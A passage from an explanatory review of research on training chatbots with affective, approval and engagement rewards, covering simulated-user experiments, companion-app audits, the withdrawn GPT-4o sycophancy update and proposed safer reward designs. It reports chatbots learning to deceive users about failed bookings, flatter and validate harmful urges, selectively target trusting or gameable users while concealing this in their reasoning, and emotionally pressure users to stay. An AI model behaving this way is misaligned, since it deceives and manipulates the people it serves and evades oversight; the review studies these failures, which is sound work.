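Such reasoning is weak evidence of what drives the chatbot. In another conversation, it wrote that it had to validate a user's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. But each therapy conversation in training ended after one reply, so the chatbot was never rewarded for a return visit. It may have picked up the motive from stories about manipulative therapists. It was also told to keep asking why it wanted each goal, because gentler instructions had produced only vague claims about benefiting the user.

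### Adding safety data and filtering the conversations

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using examples of harmless and harmful replies from two public collections. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot nevertheless did better on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language.

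| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The therapy chatbot trained with safety data looks much safer in the tests than the original model, although it still encouraged users' harmful urges. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users looks normal because the tests contain no signs that a user is susceptible to manipulation.

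The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the update. Williams and colleagues tried filtering with a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, especially in therapy conversations, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

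The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-act settings, it missed subtle steering, even though it had access to the booking errors and instructions to treat hiding them as deception. In the therapy-talk and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful, seemingly by learning from the borderline cases that remained. If users consistently rate a slightly worse reply above a slightly better one, the chatbot may go further in that direction than any example in its training data.

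With the filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped inventing bookings and began to discourage people from making them. When the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass but disliked subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles are tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a false booking, which the user would discover on arrival. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains after each fix.

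### How much depends on the simulation

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and people who take a risk always enjoy it. In therapy talk, the simulator's instructions for gameable users are to reward support for harmful urges, so such support predictably earns a high reward. The experiment can't show how many real people rate replies this way, or whether a chatbot would still identify them if their feedback were rare and inconsistent.

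The booking result depends least on unusual users, because anyone who can't see the error may thank a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist. The chatbot is rewarded as long as the user rates it before discovering the error, which is normal for a thumbs up. Feng and colleagues' sentiment-trained booking assistant had a milder form of the same problem.

Several other conclusions hold despite the unrealistic details. Training on approval can undo a model's safety training, a chatbot can learn to behave badly with only some users, and standard tests can miss this behavior. Conversations of one or two replies were enough to produce all of these results. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not rise much further. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow manipulation, such as fostering dependence over months.

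Simulated users could bias the results in either direction. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares models' conversations with real and simulated users, found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less sycophantic than the models. This may make simulated users easier to win over than real people. But when a person became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same in its next reply, whereas it tended to become less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. Simulations might therefore miss how a person and a chatbot can make each other increasingly agreeable.

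### Trusting and sceptical users

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) reproduced the targeting result with a larger model. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to answer people who ask whether a delusional idea is true. For example, one person suspects that the new streetlights contain cameras that watch their every move.

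The chatbot also sees summaries of the person's earlier conversations, one of which reveals whether they trust AI. A trusting user might have let the assistant grade students' papers without checking its work, while a sceptical one might have insisted on verifying what it said about a sale. Training rewards the chatbot for agreeing with trusting users and for replying sensibly to sceptical ones. Every saved version of the model that Biddulph and Carroll tested agreed with at least 20% of the trusting users' delusions. In an example of a rewarded reply about the streetlights, the chatbot praises the user's intuition and cites a study to support it.

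As in the earlier work, the researchers built the bad incentive into the reward. This time they asked whether anyone could see what the model had learned. The trained model's reasoning rarely mentioned that it was treating trusting users differently, so someone reading it would often miss the problem.

They compared this with prompt optimisation, which leaves the model's weights alone. A second language model reads a batch of conversations and their rewards, rewrites the chatbot's written instructions, and keeps the new version if it gets a higher reward. The same strategy emerged, but the instructions now usually stated it in plain English. Deleting those lines reduced the agreement with delusions and improved the replies, although the reward fell. In most of these runs, they explicitly asked the second model to look for loopholes, which made loopholes easier to find. A smaller test without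 that request still suggested that the instructions were more revealing than the trained model's reasoning.

### A test with emotion scores

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the emotion-score reward itself in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They used RLVER, Wang and colleagues' method of rewarding a chatbot for the simulated user's final mood, and changed only the share of users who privately want validation. That share is 24.6% in the original RLVER data, which matches the share of characters who want praise or want to hear that they are not at fault.

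The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that RLVER used, with shares of 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

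Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%. When they were included, it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share of users. The emotion reward therefore caused flattery with RLVER's default mix of users, but not by itself.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. In the six runs with shares of 24.6% and 50%, the chatbot's endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they did not ask.

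The chatbots had not lost the ability to tell the two groups apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues show this with signal-detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily the judge says yes. If H is the share of blameless posters endorsed, F the share of posters at fault endorsed, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are:

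- discrimination: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)
- criterion: c = −½(Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F))

The untrained model had H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, which gives d′ of about 0.69 and c of about 0.07. If training raised H to 0.78 and left d′ unchanged, F would have to rise to about 0.53, and c would fall to about −0.43. The actual results followed this pattern. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered c by 0.46, and d′ rose slightly.

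This differs from what Williams and colleagues found because RLVER's chatbot isn't given the user's goal, and the user's opening message reveals little about it. When the researchers stated the goal during training, the chatbot began targeting users according to it. It endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but endorsed at-fault users with other goals less often than the untrained model did.

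In the earlier example with invented ratings, a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would get better ratings by being honest unless at least 45% of them were gameable. The threshold was that high because the other users rated encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If they rated encouragement 7.5, the threshold would fall to about 8%. RLVER's simulated users are often this forgiving, since they can respond well to general encouragement that misses what they want. That may be why a quarter of the users was enough to change how the chatbot treated everyone.

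The effect also appeared, though less clearly, in models that other teams have released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models trained for empathy endorsed them more often than the models they started from did. Endorsement rose by 3 to 6 points, depending on the judge, in one of RLVER's own models, and from 30% to 64% in Kardia-R1. These models differ from their starting points in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The researchers had predicted the effect for two specific models before testing and found it clearly in only one.

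The main experiment has limits too. It used only one family of models to simulate the user, and it tested single replies to English posts. The model that played the user also judged the replies, but a second judge from another family gave similar results, and both agreed well with human annotators. The study measured only sycophancy, not whether the chatbots would deceive users or encourage dangerous acts, as those in the 2024 experiment did.

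### Rewards from real users

Two projects that used real people's feedback found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with "Love". At the strongest setting, "Love" reactions rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. At a gentler setting, the reactions rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The chatbot also learned to attract these reactions with a cheerful "Bye!", which appeared in 2.8% of its turns at the strongest setting, four times the usual rate.

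*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot in public use, offers a likely explanation. Users tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so a model that predicts thumbs up learns to score pleasantries highly. The team links this to the flattery that appeared in ChatGPT. The team stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

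A needless goodbye is much less harmful than telling an addict to take drugs. But it is the same kind of failure as the "Haha!" that exploited Larson's laughter reward, and here the reactions came from real people.

### Training the style instead of the reaction

A chatbot can also become less reliable without being rewarded for anyone's reaction. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to imitate chatbot answers that a language model had rewritten in a warmer style. It had been instructed to add caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every fact unchanged. On average, the warm models' error rate was between 7 and 8 percentage points higher than the original models', and about 11 points higher when the user's message stated a mistaken belief.

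These models were not trained on users' reactions, so they can't have learned that flattery is rewarded. Perhaps warmth and agreement occur together so often in human writing that training a model to show one also makes it show more of the other.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, propose instead that the extra training itself lowered accuracy. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with warm answers and once with the original ones. Accuracy often fell at least as much with the original answers as with the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, one Llama model dropped from 74% to 65% with either version. On school mathematics, it fell from 39% to 25% with the original answers but rose to 41% with the warm ones.

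This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for the general loss of accuracy. It is less conclusive about sycophancy, because even before any extra training, the models resisted the user's opinion in under 7% of cases on that test, which left little room to get worse.

The test with emotion scores also separates warmth from flattery. In the models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 6 to 25 points, while a standard measure of emotional validation hardly rose. One human annotator labelled 52 replies as warm but still naming the poster's fault, and each of the two automatic judges misclassified only seven of them as endorsements.

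## What has happened in chatbots that people use?

Few companies have disclosed that they reward a chatbot directly for its users' emotions. Most train their chatbots on approval, and some also use measures of engagement, such as how long people talk and whether they come back. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that retention targets and usage-based pricing also favour chatbots that keep a conversation pleasant and moving.

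These products therefore give only indirect evidence about affective rewards, and their effects are hard to trace to a cause. A chatbot may flatter people because its training rewarded flattery, but its written instructions, its memory of earlier conversations or the character it plays could also cause this. The effect of flattery also depends on the user's situation. Someone with close friends to consult may ignore a compliment that an isolated person comes to rely on.

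### A companion app that selects for engagement

Chai is an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company behind it tried to make people talk for longer and return more often:

1. They trained GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
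2. They trained a smaller model on logs of Chai conversations to predict whether a reply would engage the user. A reply counted as engaging if, for example, the user went on to send another message.
3. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, the smaller model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Choosing among drafts can greatly change what users see, though it is not strictly reinforcement learning, because the scores never change the chatbot itself. If one draft in ten hints at a secret, and the scoring model always gives those drafts the highest scores, users would see a hint in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of replies with four drafts and 81% with sixteen. In Irvine and colleagues' tests, going from four drafts to sixteen lengthened conversations by about 14%. They kept to four because more drafts cost more and take longer, and each second of delay shortened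 conversations by about 3%.

To measure retention, they gave groups of new users chatbots with different scoring models and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
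| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The best scoring model increased the number of users active on day 30 by about 30%, for example from 100 to 130 out of every 1,000. The three retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The fewest extra users came back with the scoring model that prolonged conversations the most, so two measures of engagement can favour different replies. Users' star ratings were less useful. About 84% were the maximum, four stars, and a model trained to predict four-star ratings hardly lengthened conversations.

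The groups differed only in how the app chose replies, so the results show that a reward for engagement can change how people use a chatbot. Irvine and colleagues did not measure mood, loneliness or well-being, so it is unclear from the results whether the users were better or worse off. They assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

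People also keep talking out of curiosity, annoyance or politeness. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. People said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three sets of real chatbot conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

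De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers looked for replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for instance by expressing hurt or ignoring the farewell. They found such replies in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none on the sixth, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' well-being.

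Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these replies, so the audit suggests that product design is partly responsible for them. The audit can't show whether the other apps' replies came from a training reward, written instructions or the characters, some of which users had created. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its developers had published a method for increasing retention two years earlier. Selecting for engagement evidently doesn't have to make a chatbot cling when users say goodbye, although Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the audit.

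De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six prewritten replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
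| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Some of the increase is just good manners, since people who are told that there is one more thing to say will usually ask what it is, whereas a wish for a peaceful day needs no answer. But the other replies also kept people longer, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. People who got the teasing reply stayed because they were curious. Anger led people to send more messages, but not to stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three quarters of the users had said again that they wanted to leave.

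An engagement reward would count all of these extra messages as a success. A reward based on an accurate measure of enjoyment would do little to favour the manipulative replies, so an affective reward might do less harm here than an engagement reward. A reward for arousal would be riskier, because anger raises arousal. The tactics may not benefit the company for long, since in a later experiment they made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app or criticise it to others.

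### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the imaginary tutoring robot, changing the weights of the rewards seems to have changed which behaviour earned the most reward.

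Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It decided to release the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

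By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's written instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

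This incident implicates the training reward more directly than the others in deployed chatbots. The result resembles what Williams and colleagues had found in simulations the year before. It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and added more recent data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

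The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used such ratings, along with users' preferences and usage, to decide whether the training had gone well. If people like being flattered, both the training and the trial will favour a model that flatters them. RLVER's test had a similar weakness, since the simulated user that supplied the reward in training also graded the chatbot.

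### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. They first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about conflicts. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

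Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to one that did not endorse them. Afterwards they answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

People who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a single reply. Flattery had larger effects there, making people feel 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points less willing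 to make amends. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Making the tone warm or machine-like did not change these judgements, which fits the evidence that warmth and flattery are separate. People trusted the source of a reply more when they thought it was human, but the flattery influenced their judgements no more than when they thought it was an AI.

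The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones and had no neutral chatbot. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The "dependence" in the title refers to people saying after one session that they wanted to use the chatbot again, which is much weaker than the dependence of a user who has stopped seeing friends.

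These experiments suggest that the chatbot's replies caused the effects, but they don't show whether the training reward led to those replies, because the researchers did not vary it. Participants did rate flattering replies higher, though, so a company that used their ratings as a reward would train its model to flatter.

What people report after a conversation may also differ from what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a real donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person, or getting no advice. People found the AI advisers more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. This result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because deciding on a donation is different from being in a quarrel, where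 people badly want to hear that they are right. But it suggests that people's trust in an adviser may not be good evidence of its influence on them.

### Advice that people follow without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial from the UK AI Security Institute, looked at a longer-lasting outcome. The researchers recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants what they had done and how they were.

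In the advice groups, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the advice was mostly about hobbies. More than 60% had followed it even when it had serious consequences or was hard to reverse. People can be more selective, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if the AI justified it badly.

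The advice did not measurably improve people's well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group, by 0.09 on a score that combined several questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been due to chance. Between 6% and 8% of people moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every group, so the advice doesn't seem to have caused it.

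Because everybody talked to the same model, the trial provides little evidence about the training reward. The early dip probably occurred because discussing a problem is less pleasant than discussing a hobby. But an agent rewarded for people's mood at the end of a conversation would have had an incentive to steer them from their problems to their hobbies, even though the topic made no difference to their well-being a few weeks later.

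When the chatbot had information about the user, such as their age and answers to questions about their problem, 77.7% of users followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly better. Having this information could also make a chatbot's bad advice more influential. Across the advice groups, a chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. Flattery did predict this in a later exploratory analysis, but people who invite flattery may also be more inclined to take advice.

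Two features of the trial limit what it shows about chatbots in general. It had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than talking to nobody. The researchers also used a filter to block harmful advice before anyone saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

### Comfort, and grief when it is taken away

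Other studies give a more favourable picture. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and for warmth and effectiveness. They also rated GPT-4o as more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5, but preferred it on every other measure. The experts judged only the text of the advice and did not follow anyone who had acted on it.

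Companions can also relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found this in earlier research, which included a study of people who talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief came largely from feeling heard, a benefit that a well-measured affective reward could in principle increase. A week is too short to show whether the companion also takes the place of friends.

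Users disagree about flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the compliments merely irritating. One complained that every answer began by praising the question. Others tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, asking the same question in different ways, or checking its answers against another company's model.

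Some had more serious complaints. A user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT gave alarming figures about illness when asked and then offered more, which kept the anxiety going. Others worried about isolated or unwell people who came to depend on its praise. But some people in those circumstances, including people dealing with trauma or chronic loneliness, deliberately sought affirmation and said it helped. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern and 1.4% was about addiction, but these are rough counts based on lists of words. Noshin and colleagues had also searched for posts about flattery and related subjects, so the figures don't measure how common such experiences are among ChatGPT's users.

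These users' accounts depend heavily on their circumstances. The same reassurance can help one person through a bad night and keep another from seeing a doctor. A chatbot that learns only from people's immediate reactions would get a similar reward in both cases.

Users' attachment becomes most visible when a company changes its product. Replika's users reported something like grief when the app removed its erotic role-play, according to De Freitas and colleagues. ChatGPT users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, only months after many had complained that it was too flattering. Anderson and colleagues take the two waves of complaint as a sign that a single default personality can't suit every purpose, though the complaints may also have come from different people. The protests show that users valued GPT-4o, but they don't show whether it was good for them, or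 whether users were attached to its flattering manner or to its familiarity.

### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. They argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of recklessly pursuing profit.

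OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Florida had already sued the company in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private lawsuits were under way. Two days after the eight states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

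These are allegations, not court findings. They concern the product as a whole, and a chatbot's agreeable manner could come from the training reward, written instructions or both. A court would also have to consider what else was happening in each user's life.

The experiments are of limited use for understanding such cases. Anderson and colleagues describe families' accounts of people who relied more and more on a chatbot over several weeks, slept little and withdrew from others. Luettgau and colleagues, partly for ethical reasons, studied single short conversations with people from the general population, and they warn that their results can't show whether prolonged use is safe for vulnerable people.

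## What can make such training safer?

Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations and mixed in safety examples, but their chatbots still learned to manipulate users because manipulation still earned a higher reward. Other remedies change what earns the reward, when someone judges the agent, or which effects of its actions count toward its reward.

### Aiming for a level of feeling

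An agent that maximises an emotion score always gains by raising it. A designer can instead reward the agent for matching the score to a target, as in the racing game. For a score, h, from 0 to 100 and a target, t, the reward could be 1 − |h − t|/100. With a target of 70, an honest reply that leaves the score at 68 earns 0.98, and a flattering one that leaves it at 95 earns 0.75.

In that game, matching experts' arousal produced far better driving than maximising arousal, but the researchers had a record of what experts felt at each moment of the race. Nobody has such a record for a woman whose father has just died, and a fixed target of 70 would reward a chatbot for hurrying her out of her grief. The target has to depend on the situation, so somebody must decide how people ought to feel in each one.

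A target can also give the agent a new reason to change the person. Suppose the target mood is 70, and a user with a busy social life has good days at 90 and bad days at 50. Each is 20 points from the target, so the chatbot earns 0.80 a day. If it could make the user dependent and hold their mood at 70, it would earn 1.

### Rewarding accuracy as well as comfort

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, rewarded a chatbot for accuracy while training it to improve users' moods. They started from Qwen3-8B and used simulated conversations about emotional problems, technical faults, medical questions and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and also judged the replies. The reward for a conversation was

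R = Σ(a × accuracy + b × notes + c × foresight − d × overthinking) + e × (final mood − initial mood)

where the sum runs over the chatbot's turns and the letters a to e are weights. The notes are the chatbot's private reasoning about the facts, the user's needs and feelings, and how to respond. For foresight, the chatbot takes the user's role and predicts how its reply will affect them. The overthinking term discourages needless reasoning.

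The chatbot first learned emotional reasoning from texts and from a stronger model's examples, without any reward, and then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of replies that a language model judged factually correct.

| Conversations | Before training | After the first stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 73.4% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
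| Technical help | 94.4% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Medical questions | 87.5% | 76.1% | 91.9% |
| Paper reviews | 83.8% | 78.9% | 86.7% |

Training the chatbot on examples of empathy lowered its accuracy by up to 11 points, but reinforcement learning then raised accuracy above its original level. The chatbot's empathy scores also rose, so comfort and accuracy can improve together. But Zhang, Li and colleagues did not train a version with only the accuracy term removed, so it is unclear how much that term contributed. They also acknowledge the usual weaknesses of simulated users and model judges.

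The foresight term protects users less than its name suggests. The judge scores whether the predicted reaction is plausible and fits the chatbot's strategy, not whether it is good for the user, so a chatbot could score well by correctly predicting that flattery will please. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that looking n steps ahead leaves out at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, this limit falls only from 9 to 7.3 as n goes from 1 to 3, so the guarantee is weak. In practice, three steps worked better than one, but beyond three, prediction errors cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

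An accuracy reward should work best against false statements, such as a made-up booking. But the formula adds the mood and accuracy rewards together, so a comforting falsehood still raises the total if the gain in mood outweighs the loss for inaccuracy. Flattery can also avoid false statements. For example, if a chatbot tells someone that they were right to walk out on a friend, the claim can't be checked by looking up a fact.

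### Penalising replies that mirror the user's emotion

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, worry about chatbots that answer anxiety with matching emotion and so make a passing fear seem justified. They argue that adult raters prefer soothing replies, while adolescents need practice in handling distress. They propose the reward

R = R_helpful − λ × max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

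where x is the user's message, y is the reply, and E is a program that turns the emotional tone of a text into a list of numbers. The function sim measures how similar the two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The threshold τ sets how much similarity is free of charge, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Jiao and colleagues suggest a threshold of τ = 0.3 and a penalty weight of λ = 0.1. If a panicky message gets a panicky reply with a similarity of 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. A calm reply with a similarity of 0.2 incurs no penalty. Because the penalty stops at the threshold, the chatbot gains nothing by contradicting the user's mood.

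Nobody has yet trained a chatbot with this formula, and the suggested weight looks small. The penalty cannot exceed 0.07, so mirroring still increases the total reward whenever it raises the helpfulness score by more than that. The formula also measures tone rather than agreement, so it would penalize a cheerful reply to good news but not a calm reply telling a furious user that everyone else is to blame. In the experiment that changed the share of validation-seekers in RLVER's training, flattery rose but emotional validation hardly did, so a penalty on tone might have missed most of the problem.

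Jiao and colleagues also propose that the chatbot switch to a reserved style only when a classifier detects strong emotion in the user's messages. They warn that this could be dangerous for someone in a real crisis, who needs immediate help, and that users might leave for a more flattering product. Their evidence of harm to young people is indirect. They cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.68). This doesn't show that AI use caused the lower scores, and critical thinking is not the same as coping with distress.

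### Judging a reply by what happens later

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer an optional chatbot mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. The user could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them like a coach. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether the person they are dating is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth. Rating each reply separately would not reveal this problem.

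They propose three ways to build the reward. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Training a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation takes more. Following up with people and favouring the conversations that led to less regret or more clarity takes the most.

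A method called potential-based shaping can use predictions of a conversation's outcome to help the chatbot learn which replies affected it. Suppose the predicted outcome is 0.4 at the start, 0.6 after the first reply and 0.5 after the second. Without discounting, the first reply earns an extra 0.2 and the second loses 0.1. The designer sets the prediction to 0 when the conversation ends, which subtracts another 0.5. These adjustments add up to −0.4 whatever the chatbot says, so they don't change which conversation earns the most reward. The real outcome still has to provide the main reward.

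Anderson and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not test it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a simpler version with chatbots that advise shoppers. People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot recommends one that it falsely claims has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the customer is 90% sure that the television is suitable, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its real value is −1.

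In Liang and colleagues' method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, for example that the television the customer bought lacks 8K resolution. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning the outcome, which they call hindsight feedback. Errors in the simulated outcome don't give the chatbot an incentive to lie, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

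In a test with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. The value of a choice was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

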